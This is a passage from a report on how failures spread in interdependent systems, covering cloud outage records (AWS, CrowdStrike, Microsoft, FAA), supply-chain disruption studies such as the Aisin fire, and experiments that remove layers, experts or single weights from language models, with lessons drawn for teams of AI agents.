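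Another difference is that biologists study survivors. Natural communities whose dependence led to extinction have left nothing to sample, so living ones may make dependence look safer than it is. The widespread overlap that Edelman and Gally found has also undergone a very long period of selection. A new AI system has not, and its overlap may fail when needed if nobody has tested it.

The experiments on engineered bacteria largely avoid this problem, because researchers built the communities and measured their collapses. The simple logic behind their main result also applies to software. If every part needs every other, the system cannot tolerate more than its least tolerant part, unless the parts protect one another. But the doses and ratios give no information about AI, and the experiments cover only partners that stop supplying food, so they don't show what happens when a partner passes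 on wrong answers.

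## Records of cloud and internet outages

Cloud services consist of specialized parts that depend on one another. One program stores data, another looks up addresses and another spreads traffic across servers. Many companies rely on the same parts, so outsiders notice when one breaks, and the provider often publishes an account of what went wrong.

### How often services fail

*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) covers 597 unplanned outages at 32 popular services, including Gmail, Facebook and Netflix, between 2009 and 2015. Its data come from 1,247 news reports and company reviews of the outages. About half of the services averaged at least three outages a year. Twenty-five of the 32 fell short of 99.9% uptime, which allows 8.8 hours of downtime a year, and two fell short of 99%, which allows 88 hours.

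These failures occurred even though providers keep spare parts at nearly every level. Gunawi and colleagues explain that a spare helps only if software detects the failure and switches over correctly, and the spare itself works. They found outages that began at each of these points. In one, nobody was monitoring a surge of login requests. In others, the switching software failed to start backup generators or to move data to another site.

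In the ten-unit example, a specialist and its spare failed together one day in a million, but that assumed the switch to the spare always worked. If the switch fails once in every hundred attempts, the function is lost about 11 days in a million, nearly always because of the switch.

### Failures that outlast their cause

Some outages continue after the original fault has gone. In a *metastable failure*, a temporary overload creates extra work that keeps the system overloaded. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 such failures at 11 organizations, found by searching hundreds of incident reports. These failures included at least four of the 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

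Huang and colleagues give the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background task temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to time out, and users' programs send them again, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the background task ends, capacity returns to 1,000 but the load stays at 1,400, so requests keep timing out and programs keep retrying. The service could handle the original 700 requests, but it stays down until someone turns requests away or adds capacity.

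Retries make ordinary failures rarer. If one request in a thousand is lost at random, a single retry reduces the failure rate to one in a million. But retries can also prolong large failures. They sustained more than half of the failures that Huang and colleagues studied.

Efficiency can create a similar weakness. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. If its operator adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers that handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. The operator could avoid this by accepting only 300 requests a second or buying ten times the database capacity, but either would lose most of the cache's benefit. Huang and colleagues note that operators choose to run systems in this vulnerable state because it is much more efficient.

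They attribute metastable failures to optimizations for the common case rather than to any particular bug. This resembles Carlson and Doyle's account of robust-yet-fragile systems, although the operator in this example is not dividing a fixed budget among known risks. Testing is also a limited defence. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues explain that there are too many combinations of settings and conditions to test them all, so they propose using mathematical models and simulations to find the dangerous ones.

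### Whether the losses have a heavy tail

A few long outages account for much of the recorded downtime. In Gunawi and colleagues' data for 2014, 17-year-old services had five of the year's 105 outages but 267 of its 726 hours of downtime. Huang and colleagues give durations for 18 incidents, from about ten minutes to more than three days. The median is 5.6 hours, but the two longest, at IBM and AWS, make up 56% of the total duration. If the durations followed an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the two longest would make up about a third on average.

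These figures are consistent with a heavy tail but do not establish one. Eighteen incidents is a very small sample, and Huang and colleagues chose them because they fit a particular pattern. Gunawi and colleagues had durations for only 69% of their outages. Duration is also an incomplete measure of size, since an hour without email across a continent does more harm than a day without photo uploads at one small company.

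A better estimate would need a complete record that included small outages, and providers don't supply one. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019) reports that cloud providers usually say little about their failures and sometimes don't admit them. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out that cloud services have no standard reliability evaluation, whereas public agencies evaluate the safety of cars.

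### How one blank record disrupted AWS for 14 hours

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a fault in one AWS service set off a cascade of failures in Northern Virginia on 19 October 2025. DynamoDB is a database that customers and many other AWS services use. Programs look up its addresses in the domain name system (DNS). One AWS program regularly writes a new plan for these addresses, and three copies of another program, called Enactors, put the plans into effect. The Enactors run in separate groups of data centres so that updates can continue if one fails.

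The address record went blank through an unlikely sequence of events:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran unusually slowly.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan to all the addresses.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one, relying on a check that was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor deleted old plans as part of its routine clean-up, including the one that the slow Enactor had just put into use.

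At 11:48 PM Pacific time, programs could no longer find DynamoDB. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to correct the record by hand. This sequence requires at least two Enactors, so the redundancy that protected the system from losing one also made the failure possible.

Engineers restored the address by 2:25 AM, and customers could connect again by 2:40. But the failure had already spread to EC2, the service that rents out servers. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it through a check that uses DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases expired, and EC2 cannot launch anything on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many leases that they timed out before it finished, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation.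 At 4:14 AM, engineers began to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines, and by 5:28 they had restored the leases.

New servers could then launch, but a backlog delayed their network settings. The load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, regularly check servers and remove any that fail. They checked new servers that were not yet connected, so the results alternated between failure and success even when the equipment was working. The load balancers repeatedly removed working capacity until engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36 AM.

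The disruption ended at 2:20 PM, 14.5 hours after it began. Engineers had repaired the original fault within three hours, so about 80% of the outage came afterwards. Some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, waited until the next morning for service to return.

The AWS customer support site failed in a different way. It moved to another region as planned, and it was designed to handle no response from the program that supplied account information. But the program returned invalid information, and the site locked out legitimate users. The network models leave out the risk that a wrong response will do harm that a missing one would not.

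### Identical parts that fail together

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software, and the update crashed them. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. This was a common-mode failure, like that of the ten generalist copies, because the update crashed each machine directly rather than through a cascade. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start normally, and people had to repair them one at a time.

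The two kinds of failure need different remedies. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the update to a small group of computers first, but that would not have helped AWS, whose flaw stayed hidden until a rare coincidence of timing. AWS could have limited the spread by making EC2 less dependent on DynamoDB. Removing links between computers would not have prevented the CrowdStrike crashes, because the update crashed each computer separately.

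The Microsoft outage of 12 November 2026 combined a shared flaw with a cascade. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, relies on gateway servers that pass traffic between users and their mailboxes. Microsoft (2026) found that a software defect made these servers stop responding under heavy load. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an update in July had introduced the defect. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they focused on less powerful machines, where it caused less trouble.

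On the day of the outage, maintenance had reduced capacity, and traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and video service, had moved to the same gateways. North American traffic then reached its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would not have caused a disruption without the defect.

When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to others that had the same defect. Nearly 14% of capacity was already out of service, so each remaining server was carrying about 16% more than if all had been running. Within two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding. If the traffic had stayed constant and moved entirely to the survivors, each would have faced at least five times its usual load.

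Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) uses data from internet providers to trace how the failure spread. Of the 32 locations that went offline, half lost more than half of their normal traffic within 14 minutes. Microsoft divides its network into partitions to contain failures, but these did not stop the cascade. Exchange, unlike Teams, could not move to another gateway. Attempts to connect to it rose as high as 68% above normal as phones and computers kept retrying, and servers that came back were immediately overwhelmed. Engineers could not fix the problem by undoing a recent change, because the defect was several months old.

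Sources differ on how long this outage lasted. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* gives the times in Microsoft's final report, which add up to 23 hours and 50 minutes. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, writes that his own organization lost email for nearly 18 hours, and Infoblox found that service returned to normal after about 18 hours.

Seven months earlier, rerouting traffic had ended a different Microsoft 365 disruption in a little over an hour, according to ThousandEyes' *Why Localized Failures Go Global*. Moving work away from broken equipment is a standard way to keep small failures from reaching customers, but in November it overloaded the servers that still worked. This is one of the clearest examples in these records of a protection against ordinary failures making a rare one worse.

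### Several outages within a week

The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide from about 3:30 PM to 8:15 PM Eastern time. L3Harris, which runs the FAA's telecommunications network, had been installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. According to the Associated Press's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), the FAA's administrator told Congress that a flawed fibre-optic line had interfered with the installation, but that a technician had forced the installation through. The router then flooded the network with messages. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router.

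Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) gives the agency's initial account. The flood of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. It also came from a second site, in Texas, and the network stabilized when L3Harris blocked both sites. Some radar and radio channels kept working, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. The network had no slack, but the wider system had some because halting departures gave technicians time to find the problem.

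L3Harris told the Associated Press that it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of FAA sites without disrupting air traffic control, so past upgrades gave little warning of these faults. At times the faults affected both the primary and backup lines, which meant the backup was not independent of the primary.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that a software bug delayed transactions at the bank JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. The next day, an internal update interrupted Apple's App Store and music service, and the US National Security Agency lost a classified network during maintenance. The US government said it had found no sign that the outages were linked.

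Experts quoted in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) also thought the events were mostly unrelated. The outage tracker Downdetector received nearly six million problem reports from the United States in the week ending 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five. If major outages occur at random and average five every 30 days, about one week in nine will have three or more, so such a cluster is weak evidence of a common cause or a cascade.

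Outages that do not trigger one another can still have a common cause. AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities in recent months, and companies are hurrying to fix them. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the disruptions on the increase in fixes. He linked the NSA failure directly to fixes for PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The explanation fits the other cases less well, since Microsoft's defect dated from July and the FAA's trouble began with new hardware.

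### Whether customers would do better with their own machines

Deutscher (2026), in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*, notes that the Microsoft outage did not affect organizations that ran Exchange on their own servers. Those organizations may not have less downtime overall, however. *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low* gives the service's worldwide uptime in the first quarter of 2026 as 99.526%, which is equivalent to about ten hours of downtime. With the November outage included, a customer could have lost about 34 hours over the year, not counting other failures. A company's own server would be down longer than that if it averaged three hours of downtime a month.

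Nobody can make this comparison properly from public records. Gunawi and colleagues point out that outsiders could not study outages when companies ran their own servers. A failed mail server at a small law firm still doesn't make the news. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that "no one notices when things go right," and failures that a cloud provider's spare equipment absorbs before any customer notices also go unreported in the news.

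Outage records are good evidence that small faults in shared, interdependent systems can grow into very large-scale failures. They provide little evidence on whether these systems make everyday failures rarer. To find out, researchers would need several years of downtime records from similar organizations, some with their own servers and some without.

Even if total downtime were equal, its timing would matter. Suppose 1,000 companies each lose email for 24 hours a year. If their failures are independent, about three companies are without email at any moment, and the others can carry on. If they share a provider, all 1,000 may lose it on the same day. Each company still records 24 hours of downtime, but customers and suppliers have fewer working alternatives during the shared outage. The November outage delayed court cases, and a UK pharmacy association warned that it might slow prescription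 processing.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to divide a service into isolated *cells*, each with its own equipment and its own share of the customers. With ten equal cells, a failure that stays in one affects a tenth of the customers. The drawback is that cells cannot share spare capacity. Suppose ten groups of customers each send an average of 100 requests a second, varying independently with a standard deviation of 10. To allow for three standard deviations above the average, a shared system needs capacity for about 1,095 requests a second, because the groups rarely peak together. Ten separate cells need capacity for 130 each, or 1,300 in total, which is 19% more.

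Cells must also stay isolated when one of them fails. If a failing cell passes its traffic to its neighbours, it can overload them, much as the gateway servers overloaded one another in the Microsoft outage. Cells that run the same software also share its flaws. Installing updates one cell at a time catches flaws that appear quickly, but Microsoft's defect caused no visible trouble for more than three months.

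A second remedy is to let a service keep running when the system that controls it fails. Throughout the AWS outage, existing EC2 servers stayed healthy, even though customers could not reliably launch new ones. But only customers who already had enough servers running could benefit fully.

Suppose a company needs 60 servers and spreads them across three groups of data centres. It could run 20 in each group and launch 20 replacements if one group fails, but that plan relies on the launch system working during the failure. To survive the loss of a group without launching anything, it needs to run 30 in each, or 90 in total, and pay for 30 extra servers (50% more) that it may never need.

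Copies of data in other regions also helped. AWS reports that customers with DynamoDB replicas elsewhere could still use them, though updates to and from Northern Virginia were delayed. These customers pay for the extra copies and may have to act on old information, such as an outdated count of the seats left on a flight. Using another region does not protect customers if a service they rely on has a hidden dependence on the failed region. For about an hour and a half, some Redshift users in every AWS region could not run queries because the software checked their identity through a service in Northern Virginia.

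Operators can also limit automatic responses. After the outage, AWS decided to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This protects against false alarms but could keep more faulty servers in use when the alarms are correct. In more than 55% of the metastable failures that Huang and colleagues studied, engineers directly reduced the load, for example by turning requests away. Some customers then temporarily lose service so that the system can recover for everyone.

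These measures could be adapted for teams of AI agents. If the planning agent fails, the others could finish the tasks they already have, as the running servers did. This is safe only if the plan is sound, because an agent following a bad plan will do more damage the longer it continues. Agents that rely on the same model could also limit how often they retry failed requests. This would reduce the risk of a retry storm but leave unfinished some tasks that another attempt would have completed.

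## Records of supply-chain disruption

Outage reports show how failures spread, but they rarely include a fair comparison with systems that escaped. Natural disasters make such a comparison possible for supply chains, because whether a hurricane hits a supplier is unrelated to how well its customers run their businesses. Economists can compare firms whose supplier was in the storm's path with similar firms whose suppliers were not, and estimate how much damage comes from depending on a disrupted supplier.

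### Suppliers that are hard to replace

In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) made this comparison for 41 major US disasters, mostly hurricanes, between 1978 and 2013. Listed US companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, which reveals who depends on whom. To avoid counting direct damage to customers, Barrot and Sauvagnat left out pairs of firms headquartered within 300 miles of each other.

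After a disaster hit suppliers, their sales growth fell by 3 to 5 percentage points for three quarters. Their customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 points, compared with an average growth rate of 10%, although these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of the customers' costs. The customers' sales did not rebound later, so the sales were lost rather than delayed. Customers suffered no such loss when a disaster hit a former or future supplier.

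Barrot and Sauvagnat then separated *specific* suppliers, which are hard to replace, from the others. They used three measures: whether the supplier's industry mostly makes goods without a standard market price, how much the supplier spends on research relative to its sales, and how many patents it has recently obtained. On each measure, suppliers above the median counted as specific. The table gives the fall in customers' sales growth, in percentage points, after allowing for the customers' size, age and profitability.

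| Measure of specificity | Disaster hits a specific supplier | Disaster hits a replaceable supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Non-standard goods | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Research spending | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Patents | 3.4 | 1.6 |

None of the falls in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Judging by the standard errors, the gap between the two columns is clear for the first measure but could be due to chance for the other two. The disasters did not hurt specific suppliers more than replaceable ones, so the difference came from the effect on their customers.

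The damage also reached the customer's other suppliers, whose sales growth fell by 3.8 percentage points even though no disaster had hit them. For example, a factory that cannot get engines also stops buying tyres. In total, each dollar of sales lost by the suppliers hit by disasters led to $2.40 of lost sales among their customers.

Barrot and Sauvagnat's study is strong evidence that dependence on a hard-to-replace part amplifies damage. It reports average effects, so it does not show whether losses have a heavy tail. They also did not measure what customers gain from specialized parts in ordinary years, so the study cannot show whether specialization makes everyday failures rarer.

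### How far the 2011 earthquake spread

*Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), by Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, traces the effects of the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, and the nuclear accident that followed, through a network of firms. The disaster devastated part of the northeast, but the four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output. Carvalho and colleagues used records from a credit-reporting agency to map the suppliers and customers of about 750,000 firms. They excluded firms based in the four prefectures and compared the rest with firms at least five supply-chain links away from the disaster area.

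| Relationship to firms in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Customers | 3.8 |
| Customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Suppliers | 3.1 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

The effect weakened with distance but was still 2.1 points among customers four links away. Some of the firms may have had factories in the disaster area. Among firms with a single site, the fall for direct customers and suppliers was smaller, at 2.3 points. Power cuts do not explain the pattern, because it also appeared in western Japan, which has a largely separate electricity grid. When Carvalho and colleagues replaced the real links with random ones, the effect almost disappeared.

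They then used an economic model to estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth over the following year by 0.47 percentage points. Growth had previously averaged 0.6% a year. Without trading links between the disaster area and the rest of Japan, the estimated reduction was 0.21 points, less than half as large.

Carvalho and colleagues also estimated the effects of a future earthquake in the Tokai region, a manufacturing centre. Their largest scenario covers 95,640 firms, 4.6 times as many as the 2011 disaster area, and reduces growth by 2.17 percentage points, also 4.6 times as much. In this model, dependence multiplies losses by a fairly steady factor, unlike in the model of coupled networks by Buldyrev and colleagues, where a little more damage can make the whole system suddenly collapse.

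How easily firms can replace an input depends on how long they have. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is above 1 when firms readily switch between inputs and below 1 when they mostly need the inputs together. Carvalho and colleagues estimated it at 1.18 over a year. They cite one study that found 0.20 to 0.62 over a quarter and another that found 4.7 to 8 over seven years. The studies cover different countries and kinds of input, but the pattern is plausible, because a firm that could replace a part within a year may still have to stop production in the week it loses that part.

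### The Aisin fire

A 1997 fire at an Aisin Seiki plant showed how quickly firms can sometimes replace a lost source of parts. Toyota bought nearly all its proportioning valves, a brake part, from that plant. Each valve was about the size of a pack of cigarettes and cost at most 1,400 yen. Toyota had only two or three days' supply because it practised *just-in-time* production, in which parts arrive shortly before a factory needs them.

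In *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group*, Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997) used interviews at six of the companies involved to reconstruct the events. The fire destroyed the valve lines early on Saturday, 1 February. On Monday, Toyota announced that it would shut down 20 of its 30 assembly lines, and on Tuesday and Wednesday almost all of its plants were closed. Without the valve, Toyota could not finish cars that would each have brought in about 2.3 million yen.

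Aisin asked other companies for help within a day of the fire. Koritsu Sangyo, a supplier with 320 employees, had a prototype ready on Monday and was making valves in volume on Tuesday. About 70 firms eventually made the valves, most for the first time. One of them, the sewing-machine manufacturer Brother Industries, had never made a car part. Some Toyota plants reopened on Thursday, and by the following Monday all were running, at close to 90% of planned output. A week later, Aisin itself was making less than a tenth of the valves.

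This was an example of degeneracy, because the other firms used general-purpose machine tools that normally made different things. Aisin's destroyed lines had been built for one product, and no identical spare existed. Denso, another large supplier, also sent some of its usual work to outside firms to free about 40 machines for valves. Whitacre and Bender's simulations show similar chains of reassignment, where one part takes over another's job and a third covers for the first. Unlike the simulated proteins, these substitutes were much slower than the equipment they replaced. Denso began with 1,600 valves a day, while the Aisin plant had made 32,500.

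The recovery also required much more than suitable machines:

- Aisin supplied drawings and raw materials, and checked every valve that came back. Each needed at least 70 inspection steps.
- Engineers at Denso adapted the drawings to general-purpose machines, and Aisin passed their solutions on to the other firms.
- Toyota sent at least 300 people to Aisin.
- Companies started work without agreeing on payment, because they trusted Toyota and Aisin to treat them fairly and wanted future orders.

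Many firms still declined because they lacked the equipment or skills. The valve was also an old design with little secret technology. A patented part, of the kind Barrot and Sauvagnat counted as specific, would probably have been harder to reproduce. This is also only one case, and it became well known because the recovery was so fast.

### What stocks and second sources cost

Carmakers with slightly larger stocks did better after the fire. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire*, Isuzu had five days' worth of valves and Suzuki three or four, and neither had to stop production. Mitsubishi, with about two days' worth, closed some lines. Isuzu and Suzuki also gave priority to models that did not use Aisin's valve, so stock size may not fully explain the difference.

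In hindsight, a larger stock of valves looks worth the cost. Ten more days' supply would have cost at most 455 million yen and might have lasted until other firms could make enough. Nishiguchi and Beaudet estimate the unavoidable losses at 20 to 30 billion yen, even after Toyota used overtime to make up most of the missing cars.

But a car has more than 30,000 parts, and nobody knew which one would run out. Suppose that parts make up half of a car's price and that holding stock costs 10% of its value each year. At Toyota's planned output of 15,500 cars a day, ten days' stock of every part would be worth about 180 billion yen. Holding it would cost about 18 billion yen a year, almost as much as the fire cost Toyota. Stock also protects only against interruptions that end before it runs out.

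A second supplier can cover a longer interruption, but splitting the orders gives up savings from large-scale production and complicates quality control. Nishiguchi and Beaudet cite unconfirmed reports that Toyota would keep buying almost all of these valves from Aisin. None of the firms they interviewed planned to abandon just-in-time production. The Strategic Management Society reports that Toyota has kept to it, and that in 2025 Toyota was the only Japanese company among the world's 50 most valuable. Toyota's success shows that a firm can prosper with thin stocks, though a firm ruined by a longer interruption would not appear on such a list.

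Finding a new supplier after a disaster is cheaper than paying for a backup in advance, but the new supplier may come too late. In an earlier version of the earthquake study, Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with partners in the affected areas tended to form new trading relationships. Their sales growth still fell over the year, so the new partners did not fully make up for the old ones.

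### Why firms may stop at the edge of collapse

Each firm weighs its own losses against the cost of protection. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) models what happens when every firm in a long supply chain does this. In the model, a product needs several customized inputs, and a firm may have more than one supplier for each. Any supply relationship can fail independently, for example because of a strike or a late shipment. A firm can produce only if it gets every input from at least one supplier that can itself produce.

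Suppose each firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. Let *x* be the chance that a relationship works and *r* the share of suppliers able to produce. A particular supplier then delivers with probability *xr*, and both suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − *xr*)². The share of firms able to produce at the next stage is

next *r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)²)²

The outer square is there because the firm needs both inputs. Starting with *r* = 1 for firms that need no customized inputs, and applying the formula once per stage, gives these results:

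| Chance that a relationship works | Firms producing after 5 stages | After 10 stages | After 15 stages | After 15 stages if each firm needs only one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| 85% | 90% | 87% | 87% | 97% |
| 80% | 74% | 42% | Less than 0.1% | 94% |
| 75% | 47% | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% | 89% |

With 15 stages, production falls by a tenth when the chance drops from 90% to 85%, and nearly to zero when it drops further to 80%. In an infinitely long chain, the share of working firms drops from 79% to zero when the chance reaches about 84%. Elliott and colleagues call this point a *precipice*. Chains in which each firm needs only one customized input do not have one.

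Firms in the model can make their relationships more dependable by spending money, for instance on better contracts or on finding more suppliers. But each firm pays the whole cost while its customers, and their customers, share the benefit, so firms spend too little. If production is very profitable relative to the cost, they still spend enough to stay clear of the precipice. If it is barely profitable, the chain cannot operate at all. Elliott and colleagues proved that across a range of conditions between these two cases, firms' choices leave the chain on the precipice.

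Such a chain copes well with separate mishaps, because they average out across many firms. It collapses when every relationship becomes slightly less dependable at once, as might happen when banks tighten credit or shipping slows everywhere. This robust-yet-fragile behaviour has a different origin from the forest's. The forester in highly optimized tolerance (HOT) accepts rare large fires in exchange for a higher yield. Here, a planner responsible for the whole chain would never choose the precipice, because slightly more spending by everyone would avoid an enormous loss. If one product reaches the precipice, so does every product that depends on it.

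The theory explains how such fragility could arise, but it does not show that any real industry is fragile in this way. It applies best when several companies build AI services on top of one another's and each chooses its own safeguards. A single company that runs a whole team of agents is more like the planner. The length of the chain also matters. With five stages, production in the table declines steadily, without a sudden drop.

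### What changes when the part is software

Barrot and Sauvagnat, writing for VoxEU, expect their results to extend to divisions within one firm, where one division makes a part that the others need. An agent team with a single owner has the same structure. The owner could measure how specific each component is by switching it off and recording how long it takes to get a substitute working and how much worse the substitute performs. Like the general-purpose machine tools in the Aisin recovery, a general AI model can take over an unfamiliar task, though perhaps less well. A model trained on a company's private data would be harder to replace.

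An operator that holds a copy of a model can replace a failed machine within minutes, without the drills and drawings needed to make replacement valves. However, the copy has any flaw that the original has.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this shifts the risk. Suppose a specialist model stops ten times a year because of hardware faults that each take a day to repair, and once every ten years because of a flaw that takes five days to fix. The average downtime is 10.5 days a year, and the flaw accounts for 5% of it. If the operator can start a copy within ten minutes of a hardware fault, the average falls to less than 0.6 days. The flaw then accounts for 88% of the downtime, because it stops every copy together and starting another doesn't help.

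Copying also spreads new flaws faster. A single faulty CrowdStrike update disabled millions of computers, whereas a fire at one plant leaves other plants intact.

Stocks are less useful for AI companies than for carmakers, which can store parts such as valves. An AI company cannot store answers to questions that nobody has asked yet, so it needs spare computing capacity, another model ready to take over, or users who can wait. Customers who reach a model only through its developer's service also cannot copy it. If the service fails, they must wait or switch to another model, which needs different instructions and tests.

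The disasters and the fire also stopped deliveries visibly. Toyota knew on the first morning which part it lacked, and Aisin could inspect every replacement. When an AI component gives wrong answers, its customers may not know that they need a substitute.

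## Experiments that remove parts of a single AI model

A generalist AI system has many internal parts, although this report has so far treated it as one unit that either works or fails. Researchers can disable these parts one at a time, as geneticists do with yeast genes, to test whether a model that needs no other system can still depend on a few specialized parts inside it.

### Layers, experts and routers

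Most large language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each list passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The *attention* part gathers information from other tokens, and the *feed-forward network* then processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to the list instead of replacing it. This arrangement, called a *residual connection*, lets information reach later layers even if one layer is missing.

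A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network in most layers with many smaller ones, called experts. A *router* scores every expert for each token, and only the highest-scoring experts process that token. The layer then adds up their results:

layer output = sum over the chosen experts of (router weight × expert's output)

*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 48 layers of 128 experts each. The router in each layer chooses eight experts per token. Each expert is a specialized part of a general-purpose model, since it handles only part of the text and is useless without the layers around it.

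### Deleting and reordering layers

Early studies found that models could lose almost any single layer and still predict ordinary text well. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that only the first layer was crucial. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers or swapped adjacent ones in eight models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, but interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) found that performance declined only gradually when the middle layers ran in reverse or random order.

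Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections explain much of this tolerance, because they let a model work like a collection of shorter, overlapping networks. The GPT-2 models, which were the most tolerant, were also trained with *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

Later experiments on newer models found similar tolerance. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) reports that removing one well-chosen layer from the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B raised its *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2.5%. Removing three layers raised it by 10.2%. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that skipping layers after the 25th barely affected the same model's accuracy on exam questions, but skipping a block that included layer 6 made its accuracy collapse.

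Removing layers does much more damage when a model has to work out an answer in several steps. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. Retraining it on the intact model's solutions to similar problems raised the score only to 51.5%. On multiple-choice tests, retrained models often kept 80% or more of their original performance. In some models, removing even one layer sharply reduced scores in mathematics and coding but barely affected summaries.

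*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that models with parts removed could often still pick the right answer from a list after losing the ability to produce it. An operator who checks such a model only with multiple-choice questions could therefore overestimate how well it works.

Losses can also grow quickly past a certain point. In *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), researchers removed half of the weights (stored numbers) from a 7-billion-parameter model. The reduced model failed to stop reasoning on 3.8% of the mathematics problems that the intact model had solved. When they removed 60% of the weights, that share rose to 16.8%.

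Researchers also cannot predict the harm from removing several parts by adding up the harm from removing each one. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) found that the combined effect on a model's output differed from the sum of the separate effects by 50% to 70%.

### Parts that compensate for one another

When an earlier part of a model is removed, some later parts change what they do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that disabling one attention layer caused another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair was incomplete, varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overcorrected.

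One cause is that a transformer rescales each token's list of numbers to a standard size before making its final prediction. If removing a part makes the list smaller, the rescaling enlarges the contributions that remain. This is closer to degeneracy than to redundancy, because no identical spare takes over.

Mixture-of-experts models may compensate too. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed single experts that the router had chosen for particular subjects, such as religion. This did not reliably do more harm than removing other experts.

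### One number among billions

In the most extreme case of fragility, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed one of the roughly seven billion numbers in Llama-7B to zero, and the model began to produce gibberish (*The Super Weight in Large Language Models*). Its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. When they kept that number and removed the 7,000 largest others instead, accuracy fell only to 69.2%. Most of the models they examined had no more than three such *super weights*, and none had more than six.

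Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all of them. In Mistral-7B, removing one number cut accuracy on a science test from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the accuracy of guessing.

They also removed the two largest numbers from each of five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights. The super weight in Llama-7B is not the model's largest number, and Yu and colleagues found it by looking for the unusually large values it produces as the model runs.

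### A few experts among thousands

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a similar dependence on a few experts. They compared switching off these *super experts* with switching off the same number of randomly chosen experts. The table shows average scores on nine general tests for models that answered directly and on five harder tests for models that reasoned step by step.

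| Model | Super experts | Intact model | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, direct | 1 of 256 | 67.8% | 49.4% | 67.8% |
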